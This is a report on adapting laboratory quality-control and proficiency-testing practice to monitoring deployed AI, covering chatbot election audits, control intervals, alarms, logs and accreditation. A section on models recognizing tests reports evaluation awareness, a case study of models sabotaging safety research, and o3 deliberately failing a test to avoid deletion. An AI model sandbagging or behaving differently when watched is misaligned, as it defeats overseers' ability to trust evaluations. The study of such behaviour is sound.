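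The choice of cases also affects what such a comparison finds. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared two versions of another mammography program on stored images from Norway. The old version gave the highest risk score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the new one gave it to 93.5%. But both versions gave that score to about 45% of 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings. A test using only cancers found at screening would have suggested a broader improvement than there was.

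The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI. Hospitals send it results from AI programs in routine use and can compare themselves with other hospitals. The registry covers ordinary patients, which PERFORMS does not, but it has no unknown samples with established answers. Like comparisons of AI findings with radiologists' reports, it therefore measures agreement, which does not establish accuracy.

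ADLM recommends outside assessment programs for clinical AI, and CLIA's rules for laboratory testing programs give some idea of what these would need. Under CLIA, a program must belong to a nonprofit organization or a government body, have at least 10 participants for each test, and use samples that resemble real patients' where possible. It also needs a scientifically defensible way to determine the correct result. A mammography program can use biopsies for this, but a program for discharge summaries would first need experts to agree on which facts a summary must include. It therefore makes sense to begin with AI tools that give one checkable answer.

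### Public audits of chatbots

Anyone can put questions to a public chatbot, so outsiders have tested these systems without waiting for an official program. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. Because the 45% figure includes sourcing problems, it is not the rate of false statements.

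The 2026 US midterm elections prompted several more audits. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the one closest to a repeated proficiency test. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The firm used the exact wording of Google's most common search suggestions as its questions. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

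In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The auditors separately counted errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day, and found them in 5.9% of answers. Error rates were about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Because the services differed so much, a voter who uses only one of them would learn little from the 13.9% average.

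Refusals complicate the comparison. When the auditors asked the voting questions in Spanish, 32% got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% in English. Under CLIA, a laboratory that returns nothing scores zero, which would be too harsh for a chatbot that sends the voter to the election office instead of answering. Gardner avoids this problem by reporting refusals separately from errors.

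Other auditors set different tasks. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, asked six chatbots for guides to the ballot at addresses in every US county, and analyzed more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and the chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, used 15 ordinary questions for each state and five that raised past controversies or disputed claims. The results of these audits can't be combined into one error rate, because a voter guide contains dozens of claims and an answer about a deadline may contain one.

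Repeating the same audit is more informative. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a regular test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Ten leading chatbots made false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But part of the rise could come from chatbots declining fewer questions.

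Most of these audits also test one question at a time, so they can miss answers that a chatbot gives only after further prompting. NPR reported its own small test of five chatbots in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, including one that said the user was in a hurry, four gave lists.

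### Testing the version that people use

Anthropic disputed Claude's result in the IFPG audit. A spokesperson told NPR that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

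This argument is at least two years old. In 2024 a Meta spokesperson called an earlier audit "meaningless" because it did not match what a person normally sees in a chatbot (Fortune, 2024). Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* notes that Google made a similar point and that Anthropic planned to introduce its election safeguards on the Claude website first.

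The companies have a point, because the difference between the two routes can be large. Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms and found that they searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions like "Who are the candidates?" These figures don't measure whether the answers were right. A developer who uses the API may leave search off, and the model then has to answer from its training data, which may contain the deadlines for an earlier election. But many people use these models through other companies' products, which run on the API, and for them the API result may be more relevant.

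CLIA avoids this dispute by requiring laboratories to test the samples exactly as they test patients' samples. An outside auditor has to reproduce normal conditions without the supplier's help. It is probably best to use the public website or app from the start, as ISD did when it tested the default consumer models. If an auditor needs the API for speed, it should also put a random sample of the questions to the website and publish both error rates.

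### When every participant uses the same model

Laboratories in a proficiency program each have their own staff and calibration, and they use analyzers from several manufacturers. Their errors are therefore partly independent, and the average of their results is usually close to the true value. If 200 hospitals use AI to answer questions about medicines, most of them may be using the same model and so share its errors.

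Suppose 170 of the 200 hospitals in a testing program use the same AI model, and it gives the wrong maximum dose for a drug. CLIA lets a program accept an answer as correct if at least 80% of participants agree on it. A program for AI that copied this rule would accept the wrong dose, because 85% of hospitals gave it, and would grade the 30 hospitals with the right dose as wrong.

Using models from different suppliers helps, but less than it seems, because the models may rely on the same incorrect source and so agree on a wrong answer. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often made errors because they cited websites with incorrect information, and that AI appeared to have helped write some of those websites.

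A program that tests deployed AI should take its correct answers from a source outside the group it is testing, such as a state's election office, a current drug guideline or a biopsy. Comparing each site with its peers still helps to find local faults. If 49 hospitals using the same model get about 95% of the questions right and the fiftieth gets 80%, the fault is probably in that hospital's search index, instructions or settings.

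### Training on the test

An AI supplier can train a model on the test questions or add a special instruction for them. The questions can also leak into the training data by accident.

A supplier can fit its model to the test questions more easily in an outside audit than with a hospital's private control set. The auditor may publish examples of wrong answers, which the supplier then corrects. After questions from NPR, Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to questions about elections. If the next audit repeats the old questions, the auditor can't tell whether the model has improved generally or the supplier has only corrected the published mistakes. IFPG took its questions from common searches, so a supplier could guess many of them in advance. This matters less than it would for an exam, because a supplier that made its model reliable on the most common voting questions would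 have helped most voters. However, the auditor would then learn little about the model's answers to unusual questions.

### Models that recognize a test

Some models can tell, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

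An alignment evaluation tests whether a model follows its intended goals, often in an invented situation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company, would sabotage safety research. Many details of such a scenario can seem artificial. But a question about Michigan's voter registration deadline looks the same whether a voter or an auditor asks it, so the 96% figure probably overstates the problem for tests of factual accuracy. A model may also suspect a test without changing its behavior.

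The closest evidence on a factual test comes from a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the experiment, in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test with a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. This shows that a model can score much lower on factual questions than its knowledge would allow. But the experimenters gave the model a strong reason to fail, which an ordinary audit does not.

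A model might take more care when it suspects a test, and so score better in the audit than in ordinary use. For error monitoring, this possibility is more worrying than the opposite, and it would resemble what Hansen, Caudill and Boone saw in drug laboratories. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, mentions a case in which the Mythos model behaved as if it had recognized a test but showed no trace of this in its written reasoning.

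An auditor could measure how much a model's error rate changes when it detects a test by testing the same facts in two forms. A random half of 2,000 questions would look like exam questions, and the other half would look like messages from users, with typing errors and unnecessary details. If the model got 5% of the first half wrong and 8% of the second, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. It could still be due to the typing errors rather than to the model detecting a test, so the auditor would also need some untidy questions that openly mention a test.

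### Secret, fresh and blind cases

Writing new questions for every round is the simplest protection against training on the test, and an outside body can spread the cost among many hospitals. Suppose 50 hospitals join a program with 500 new questions in each round. If each reference answer takes 20 minutes of experts' time, as in the pharmacy example, writing all 500 takes about 167 hours. Grading each hospital's 500 answers at two minutes each takes another 17 hours. Sharing the reference answers would reduce the work each hospital pays for from about 183 hours per round to about 20.

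The program also needs to repeat some questions to compare rounds. It has to keep these secret, which is difficult because running a question on a supplier's model means sending it to the supplier. Secrecy also makes the results less useful to participants, since a hospital that learns only that it scored 91% can't correct its mistakes or challenge a bad reference answer. A reasonable compromise is to publish most of the questions after each round and keep perhaps a fifth secret.

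Blind cases guard against special treatment by the supplier, the model and hospital staff. In a hospital, a nurse who knows about the test could ask prepared questions through the normal screen during a shift. For a public chatbot, auditors can use ordinary accounts and spread their questions over several weeks, because a supplier could easily notice thousands of questions about voting from one account in an afternoon. Typing in 500 questions by hand, at one minute each, takes about eight hours per chatbot.

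Blind cases also carry a risk in a hospital. If a tester invents a patient with kidney failure, the model's advice may end up in a real patient's record, or a colleague may act on it. Asking only general questions about medicines avoids this risk but doesn't test the part of the system that reads patients' records. To test that part, the hospital could add invented patients to its records system, but it would have to mark them clearly for staff without letting the model see the mark.

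Even a well-designed outside test gives its results late. CLIA allows programs to report grades up to 60 days after the submission deadline. Taib and colleagues ran Lunit's program in 2023 and published the results in June 2025. Anthropic may retire a model on 60 days' notice, so a hospital could receive the grade for a version it can no longer use. An AI program would have to report within days to help hospitals choose between versions. This is possible if experts have written the reference answers in advance and software does most of the grading.

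## How often to check, and what to do after an alarm

A fault keeps producing wrong results until someone detects it, and those results can do harm until someone corrects them. The damage therefore depends on how often staff check and what they do after an alarm, as well as on how sensitive each check is. Surveys suggest that many laboratories do less than they should after an alarm.

### Choosing the interval between controls

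US rules require laboratories to run two controls of different concentrations at least once on each day of testing, according to Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams in *Frequency of QC Testing*. Westgard QC's *Chronic Questions on QC Frequency* notes that this minimum is the same whether a laboratory tests 20 samples a day or 10,000. Baumann of the Mayo Clinic told Paxton that laboratories that run more controls often run them at times that suit the staff, such as a shift change.

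In 2008 Parvin published a model that ties the interval to the number of patients. It estimates how many unacceptable results a laboratory will release because of a fault, as Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin (2008), in *The impact of QC frequency on patient results*, explain:

expected unacceptable results = increase in the share of results that are unacceptable × average number of results released during the fault

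A result is unacceptable if its error exceeds the total allowable error. A small bias is hard to detect, so the laboratory releases many results before noticing it, but few of them are unacceptable. A large bias makes nearly every result unacceptable, but the laboratory detects it at the next control. The most damaging bias is in between. It is 4.7% in one of Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin's examples, which has an allowable error of 10% and a check every 50 patients.

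Specialists call the figure for the most damaging fault MaxE(Nuf), the maximum expected number of unreliable final results. Final results are those the laboratory has released and is unlikely to correct. The usual goal is to keep this figure below one.

In this model, a large bias does little damage only if the laboratory holds patients' results until the next control passes, a practice called bracketed control. If the laboratory releases results immediately, a large bias affects, on average, half of the patients tested between two controls.

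More precise instruments need far fewer checks. In another of Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin's examples, a laboratory could test 57 patients between checks and still meet the goal. When the scatter fell by about a sixth, it could test 394.

### A trial in Barcelona

In *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories*, Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues applied this model to 35 tests on six analyzers at a hospital in Barcelona, using control results from September 2023 to March 2024. Their plan began with a strict "startup" check that had to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an important error. Lighter "monitor" checks followed during the day, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Staff ran a monitor check after each quarter of the day's expected samples, and the maximum number of samples between checks ranged from 12 to 100, depending on the test. Software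 on four of the analyzers withheld results until the controls were done, and staff withheld them by hand on the other two.

For tests with a sigma of 6 or more, the laboratory could have run 250 to 333 samples between checks and still expected no more than one unreliable result. Tests with a sigma between 4 and 5 needed four control measurements at startup. No startup rule was sensitive enough for tests with a sigma below 4, which included sodium on all three analyzers that measured it.

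The trial shows that a busy laboratory can run such a plan, but it did not measure whether patients received fewer wrong results. For each test, Costa-Pallaruelo and colleagues chose the strictest allowable error that still gave a sigma of at least 4. A less precise test could therefore get a looser limit, so "fewer than one unreliable result" is less reassuring than it sounds.

### How much damage a fault in an AI model does

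Suppose a company's language model answers 5,000 questions a day, and its error rate rises from 2% to 4%. The company's daily check of 400 questions has a 43% chance of detecting this, as calculated earlier, so detection takes an average of 1/0.43, or about 2.3, checks. The first check comes an average of half a day after the fault begins, and the rest follow daily. The fault therefore goes undetected for about 0.5 + 1.3, or 1.8, days on average. It adds 100 wrong answers a day, so it causes about 180 before the company detects it.

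The company could run the check twice a day or double the number of questions:

| Schedule | Average duration of the fault | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions once a day | 1.8 days | 180 |
| 400 questions twice a day | 0.9 days | 90 |
| 800 questions once a day | 0.8 days | 80 |

With 800 questions, an alarm limit of 28 errors gives a false alarm about every 270 days and detects the doubling 79% of the time. Two smaller checks a day require the same amount of grading and give a false alarm about every 150 days, but they catch large faults sooner. If the error rate jumps to 10%, a check of either size will almost certainly detect it, so the fault produces about 200 extra wrong answers with one check a day and 100 with two. Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin likewise recommend spreading controls among the patients' samples to limit the damage from large errors.

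Parvin's model also asks which fault would do the most damage. With the original daily check, the answer depends on whether the company can hold its outputs until the check passes:

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Chance that one check detects it | Extra wrong answers if released immediately | Extra wrong answers if held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1.3% | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 3% | 10% | 480 | 440 |
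| 4% | 43% | 180 | 100 |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 200 | Almost none |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 1,200 | Almost none |

The smallest rise in the error rate does as much damage as a fault that makes half of all answers wrong, because it lasts about 80 days. In the laboratory, by contrast, a small bias leaves most results acceptable. Holding outputs barely helps with such a small rise, so the company also has to add up its control results over longer periods. In 90 days, 36,000 control questions would produce about 830 errors instead of the usual 720. That is four standard deviations above normal, but the company could be sure of the difference only if it knew its normal error rate very precisely.

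### Which outputs can wait

A hospital can hold outputs when nobody needs them right away. If a model assigns billing codes to 5,000 records overnight, staff can run the control set at the end of the batch and release the codes in the morning. A draft discharge summary can wait a few hours, as long as it is ready before the patient leaves.

Live chat replies and sepsis alerts can't be held until the next check. Laboratories have the same problem with urgent tests such as troponin. Giannoli and colleagues accept releasing these results before the closing control, provided the laboratory has analyzed the risk and planned what to do if the control fails. A company running a live chat can check more often and keep the records it needs to correct answers later.

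A two-stage plan also makes sense for AI, because faults are more likely just after an update. A startup check of about 1,100 questions would detect a doubling of the error rate 90% of the time. The company could then return to 400 questions a day.

### Stopping, and confirming the alarm

When a control fails, the laboratory stops releasing results and measures a fresh control. Retesting a few patients' samples can also show whether the control itself caused the failure.

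Repeating the same control until it passes proves very little. Suppose an analyzer has developed a bias of 2 SD, and the laboratory rejects controls more than 2 SD from the mean. Each control then has about an even chance of passing. After one failure, there is an 88% chance that at least one of three repeats will pass, even though the bias is unchanged.

Many laboratories repeat a failed control anyway. In *2025 Great Global QC Survey Results* (Westgard, 2025), which covers more than 1,280 laboratories, 75% said they do so, and over 5% keep repeating the control until they get an acceptable result. In the United States, 89% repeat it, which Westgard QC (2025) calls "the act of a casino". Worldwide, 6.9% of laboratories release patients' results at least weekly despite a failed control, down from over 10% in 2021.

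The alarm limits explain some of this behavior. About half of the laboratories use 2 SD limits for every test, which cause many false alarms. A third have a failed control every day, and staff who see that many alarms will come to expect the next one to be false.

The same temptation exists with AI. If the error rate has doubled and staff respond to an alarm by drawing another 400 questions, the new check has a 57% chance of passing. They should add the two error counts instead. Suppose the first check finds 18 errors and the second finds 12. The second count is below its own limit of 17, but the total of 30 errors in 800 questions is above the limit of 28, so the alarm stands. If the error rate had doubled, this rule would confirm the alarm about 95% of the time. If nothing had changed, it would clear the alarm about 70% of the time.

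Staff should also check the grading, because a changed judge model or an outdated reference answer can cause an alarm, much as a spoiled vial of control material can in a laboratory.

Meanwhile, the company needs a fallback, such as the last version that passed, another supplier's model or human staff. It should test the fallback regularly, because that may have undetected faults too. If only drug-dose answers have become less accurate, the company can send those to a pharmacist and leave the rest of the service running, which may be safer than switching everything off.

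### Finding the cause and verifying the repair

Laboratory staff next work out which tests and concentrations the fault affects, when it began and what changed around that time. In Westgard's survey, 79% of laboratories said they look for the root cause before repeating the control.

With AI, staff can restore earlier versions of components one at a time, using the record of versions and settings described earlier. Kellogg and colleagues recommend deciding who is accountable for finding the cause, and checking related models when one has a fault, since models from different suppliers often share training data and methods.

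The daily check of 400 questions is too small to verify a repair. If the repair did nothing and the error rate is still 4%, the system has a 57% chance of passing. With the startup check of 1,100 questions, that chance falls to about 10%. Staff should also rerun the real questions the system got wrong.

### Correcting results already released

US rules require the laboratory to evaluate all patient results since the last acceptable run, according to FindLaw's *Standard*. The international standard ISO 15189 requires staff to retest "relevant" samples. Westgard QC's *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control* interprets this as not necessarily all samples.

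Slightly less than a third of the laboratories in Westgard's survey retest all patients' samples after a failure, and 37% retest small groups. *Quality standards and internal quality control practices in medical laboratories* (Wheeler, Blasutig and colleagues, 2023) reports more favorable answers from national professional societies. Forty of 41 said laboratories in their country take corrective action and deal with the affected results, but only 12 of the 41 said every laboratory had written procedures for quality control. The laboratories' own answers are probably more accurate, since a society can't see what each laboratory does.

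Retesting a small group can be reasonable. Giannoli and colleagues suggest options such as 10% of the samples or the square root of their number. If the old and new results for a patient differ by more than 2.8 SD, the difference is probably real. Both measurements vary, so the SD of their difference is √2 times that of a single measurement, and 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8.

A sample that small won't work for AI answers. The square root of 5,000 is about 71, and 71 answers would normally contain one or two errors, or about three if the error rate had doubled.

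The last acceptable check also doesn't reliably show when the fault began. In the example, the fault gets past at least one check 57% of the time, so staff who review answers only back to the last acceptable check will usually miss some affected ones. They would have to go back five days to have a 94% chance of reaching the start of the fault.

A judge model can reduce the work. With the judge from the earlier example, which catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, staff would read about 400 flagged answers for each affected day. At two minutes each, this would take about 13 hours and find 160 of the 200 wrong answers. Knowing the cause helps more. For example, if an outdated guideline for one drug caused the fault, staff can search the records for that drug and read every answer about it.

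Finally, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard* (2011), the laboratory must promptly send a corrected report to whoever ordered the test and, where applicable, to whoever is using the result, and must keep both the original and corrected reports. Gruber and colleagues say that if staff can't retest a sample, they should report the result as invalid.

A hospital can do much the same when its AI makes an error, by correcting the patient's record and contacting the doctor who used the answer. The message should name the patient and the error, because a doctor can't act on a warning that "some answers last week may have been wrong." The supplier of a public chatbot may have no way to reach users who didn't sign in, in which case it can only publish a notice.

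### What the logs have to contain

All of this depends on records of who received which answer. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard format called MedLog, modeled on the event logs that computer systems keep. Each time someone uses a model, the software creates a record with nine fields:

| Field | Contents | Use after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
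| Header | Time and event number | Find outputs from the affected period |
| Model | Model and version | Trace the cause |
| User | Person or program that made the request | Notify the user |
| Target | Usually the patient | Correct the right record |
| Inputs | Prompt and data | Rerun the request |
| Artifacts | Retrieved documents and other intermediate steps | Locate the fault |
| Outputs | What the user saw | Regrade the answer |
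| Outcomes | What happened afterward | Look for harm |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | Find reported errors |

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four hospital systems. In Bern, it recorded a model that predicts organ failure in intensive care. The logs showed that, among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last lactate blood test rose from under 2 hours to over 22. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests when they are less worried. This fault was dangerous because a doctor could have taken the falling risk as good news when the model only lacked recent data. Earlier tests of the model had found only a minor effect, partly because they left out periods when measurements were missing.

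The pilots are good evidence that logs can help find faults, but weaker evidence about correcting old outputs, because Noori and colleagues mainly used the logs to study how the models behaved.

The Bern pilot produced 223,840 records from 212 patients in 114 days. To limit storage, Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full details after an update and only a sample during normal operation. A hospital can estimate an error rate from a 10% sample, but can't use it to identify the patients behind the other 90% of outputs. It should therefore record at least the time, model version, user, patient and output for every use, even if it keeps other details only for a sample.

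### Privacy limits on keeping logs

These logs contain patients' medical details and show how individual doctors work. Noori and colleagues say the logs need the same protection as medical records, including compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and GDPR, the EU data protection law. They recommend restricting access, recording who opens the logs and replacing names with codes. Someone must still be able to link the codes to patients so that the hospital can notify them.

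The log can also store a pointer to the patient's record instead of a copy of the text. The log then holds less sensitive data, but the pointer has to lead to the record as it was when the model read it. If a nurse has since corrected the medication list, rerunning the request with the new list won't reproduce the error.

GDPR generally forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Correcting errors is a legitimate purpose, but the hospital needs to justify the period it chooses. Thirty days would cover most faults that a daily check can detect, but it would be too short for the rise to 2.3%, because most of the affected answers would be deleted before anyone noticed the rise. The hospital could compromise by deleting detailed inputs after a month or two and keeping the outputs and patient codes longer, at least for high-risk uses.

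### When staff can't work without the tool

Human staff can take over from the AI, but there may be too few of them. If a person needs five minutes to answer a question, 5,000 questions take about 417 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 52 people. A company that has replaced those people can't rehire them for a few hours.

Staff who remain may also have lost the skill to do the task without the model. Kellogg and colleagues warn that this can make it hard to take a language model offline even after the hospital has detected a decline. They recommend requiring professionals to practice high-impact tasks regularly without AI. Their proposal gives no schedule, so a hospital would have to find out how much practice is enough. It could, for instance, have coders work one day a month without the model and track their speed and accuracy. The coders' work would also provide reference answers that the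 model had not influenced.

Practice takes time that the tool was supposed to save. It is easier to justify for reading scans or checking doses than for formatting letters, where a day's delay does little harm.

### Who can stop a poorly performing test

Even a laboratory that follows every step may be unable to fix a fault in the manufacturer's product. In *The missing piece*, Marrington, Sinclair and MacKenzie (2026) present four British cases involving tests for calcium, testosterone, paracetamol and bilirubin. They conclude that all four will have affected patients' care and that manufacturers are responsible for most performance problems. Laboratories often buy from a single manufacturer, which can leave them with a poor method for some tests.

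In *QC / EQA / PT*, Sten Westgard (2025) highlights a question from the article: "Who does have the power to stop a poorly performing assay?" Proficiency testing programs had clearly identified biases that lasted for months. These programs can fail a laboratory but can rarely force a manufacturer to correct a test. A laboratory with a five-year instrument contract may be unable to switch. Westgard advises laboratories to write performance standards into their contracts, with penalties if the manufacturer misses them.

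Hospitals that buy AI can stop using a model, but they can't repair it or stop the supplier from selling it to others. A contract could set a maximum error rate on an agreed control set, specify who grades the answers, and require the supplier to restore an earlier version or refund fees if the model fails. The supplier will probably object to a control set it can't see, so an outside body may have to hold the questions.

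The hospital also has to decide who can stop the model outside office hours. If only a committee can, the model will keep running until the committee meets. It seems better to let the staff on duty switch to the fallback, and to require a named person to approve the restart after a successful startup check. That person shouldn't be the manager whose budget depends on the tool. Stopping a tool such as a sepsis alert can also harm patients, so the hospital should decide in advance which results justify switching it off.

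## Accreditation, inspection and legal duties

A hospital can stop checking its AI if nobody requires it to continue, even if it has planned for every alarm. A US clinical laboratory that neglects quality control can lose the right to operate. The duties to monitor AI are much weaker, and as of December 2026 most are advice, drafts or laws that don't apply yet.

### How the law enforces quality control

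Every laboratory that CLIA covers needs a certificate. A laboratory that runs anything beyond the simplest tests must also name a qualified director, who is responsible for the accuracy of its results. The director can delegate review of the control charts but remains responsible if it isn't done.

Inspectors visit about every two years. They read control results, maintenance logs, proficiency scores and training records, and check whether staff acted on failures. Laboratories must keep most of these records for at least two years. Forty failed controls with no sign of a response are a violation, even if no patient has complained.

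CMS can then demand a plan of correction, fine the laboratory, stop its Medicare payments, or suspend, limit or revoke its certificate. After a revocation, the owner and operator may not own or run any laboratory for two years. Laboratories that do only the simplest tests also need a certificate but don't get routine inspections.

### CLIA, CAP and ISO 15189

A US laboratory can choose who inspects it for compliance with the law known as CLIA. The inspector can be a state agency working for CMS or a private organization that CMS has approved, such as the College of American Pathologists (CAP). CAP explains in *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025) that it has "deeming authority", which means that its inspections can take the place of the government's.

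The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits more than 8,000 laboratories, over 600 of them outside the United States, according to its 2023 accreditation manual. It organizes its requirements into 21 checklists, which it updates every year. The inspectors come from other laboratories, and a 2018 CAP guide describes their visits as "educational, not punitive". These inspectors know the work well but may be more forgiving than a government official.

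ISO 15189 is an international standard for the quality and competence of medical laboratories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the standard, but national accreditation bodies assess laboratories and accredit them to it. France requires laboratories to have this accreditation. In the United States it is voluntary and doesn't replace a CLIA certificate.

### The Theranos inspection

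The blood-testing company Theranos had a CLIA certificate while it was giving patients unreliable results. It began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013 and ran some of them on its own device, the Edison. According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), a state inspector visited that December but saw only the room with conventional analyzers, not the one with the Edisons.

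CMS inspectors arrived at the company's laboratory in Newark, California, in September 2015, after a former employee complained. They reported that in October 2014, 29% of control results on the Edisons fell outside the acceptable range. For one hormone test, 87% did. Even with limits of 2 SD, only about 5% of results would fall outside by chance.

The laboratory had also reported 81 results for a clotting test between April and September 2015, even though its control results were erratic. Doctors use this test to set the dose of the blood thinner warfarin, so a wrong result can lead to a stroke or dangerous bleeding.

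In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that it had failed five of CLIA's basic conditions and that its problems in hematology, which includes clotting tests, put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In July CMS announced that it would revoke the certificate, fine the company and ban its owners, including the founder Elizabeth Holmes, from running a laboratory for two years. Theranos appealed, then settled in 2017. It paid $30,000 and agreed to stay out of laboratory testing for two years, and CMS withdrew the revocation.

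Theranos should have stopped the tests in October 2014 because of the control results, but inspectors arrived only 11 months later. The company did not void its Edison results from 2014 and 2015 until the spring of 2016, so a patient tested in early 2014 could have waited more than two years for a correction. In Arizona alone, about 176,000 people bought the company's tests, and Theranos eventually voided or corrected about a tenth of the results, according to the state's attorney general.

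Theranos also had a laboratory director, as CLIA requires. The dermatologist who held the post from November 2014 testified at Holmes's trial to having worked a total of five to ten hours by the following summer. CLP Magazine reports that new CLIA rules, in force since December 28, 2024, require a director who isn't routinely on site to visit at least once every six months. Visits at that minimum frequency would probably not have been enough at Theranos.

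The Theranos case shows that inspection works only if inspectors see every machine and the records are honest. The company's records were good enough to prove the failure, but somebody had to prompt the government to read them. An inspector of AI systems would need similar evidence, such as dated control results and a log of each alarm and how staff responded.

### Whether accreditation improves accuracy

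Deficiencies fell by about 40% between the first two rounds of CLIA surveys, which shows that laboratories learned to follow the rules but not how much more accurate their results became.

Studies of accuracy mostly compare accredited laboratories with others because accreditation is hard to assign at random. Buchta and colleagues (2018) examined 19 years of external blood-group testing in Austria and linked certified or accredited quality systems to better performance. However, well-run laboratories may also be more likely to seek accreditation, which could explain some of the link.

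Lam and colleagues (2018) compared about 4,400 US hospitals and found little difference in death rates between those with private accreditation and those inspected by state agencies. Among patients treated for common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. After surgery, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. Both groups were inspected, so the study doesn't show that inspection is useless. Laboratory errors also cause only a small share of hospital deaths, so death rates are a weak measure of laboratory quality.

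There is therefore only weak evidence that accreditation makes laboratory results more accurate, and it is even weaker as evidence about AI. Regulators could get better evidence for AI by introducing inspections at randomly chosen hospitals first and comparing the AI's error rates there with those at hospitals still waiting for inspection, using the same questions.

### Rules for laboratories that use AI

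The AI disclaimer in CAP's 2025 checklists is meant to protect CAP's intellectual property and does not cover monitoring AI. Earle Collum, who chairs the council that oversees CAP's accreditation programs, explained in a podcast from the College of American Pathologists (2025) that it forbids people to use AI to manipulate the checklists.

The changes to digital pathology are more useful. In digital pathology, a scanner photographs a tissue slide and a pathologist reads the image on a screen. Collum said that laboratories must now include these systems in their quality management and monitor things like scanning failures and differences between readings of the glass slide and of its image. Karen Roush, a member of CAP's checklists committee, told Newitt (2026) that CAP made the revision partly to keep up with changes in algorithms and AI.

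These checks can reveal a blurred image that would mislead a pathologist or an AI program, but they don't measure how often the program misreads a clear image. If the program is part of a laboratory test, CAP's general rules on validation probably also apply, though they were not designed for language models.

The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026), which applies to laboratories that test specimens from the state, added two standards on slide scanning in February. They require a laboratory to validate its scanning, with the director's approval, and to be able to rescan a slide if the pathologist asks. They mention AI only in a guidance note, which warns that an algorithm that helps with diagnosis "may require approval" from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. Neither standard requires the laboratory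 to monitor the algorithm's accuracy.

ISO is also drafting ISO 24051-1, a standard on AI in medical laboratories. The draft creates no duties, and even a finished ISO standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or accreditation body requires it.

### Advice for British hospitals

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from the Royal College of Radiologists, gives the most practical instructions for hospitals. Its advice is for British radiology and cancer departments and excludes language models.

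The college recommends that each department name one person to be responsible for monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. The department should check whether staff use the AI as intended, whether it processes all the relevant scans on time, and whether its findings are accurate. Where possible, staff should compare the findings with pathology results or what later happened to the patient. Each department decides how often to run these checks, with more frequent checks for riskier uses.

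In one example, the AI and the radiologists disagree on 3% of collapsed-lung cases in one audit and 8% in a later one. The college suggests reviewing those cases and monitoring more closely until staff know the cause. A more serious decline could justify suspending the tool. The guidance leaves the sample size to the department, but the sample size greatly affects how often a difference this large would arise by chance. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 5 points about one time in eight if each audit covers 100 cases, and about one time in 500 if each covers 400.

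The guidance also describes a breast screening site that upgraded the software on its mammography machines. The AI's recall rate then tripled to nearly half of the women screened, although nobody had changed the AI. Staff fixed this by recalibrating the threshold for the new images. Daily controls made from old images would have missed the fault, because the upgraded software would not have processed those images.

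British law imposes narrower duties. Radiation safety rules require hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and similar scans, including the current version of each program. Manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale. In September 2026, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published recommendations for a future system, but these are not law.

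### The FDA's questions and proposals

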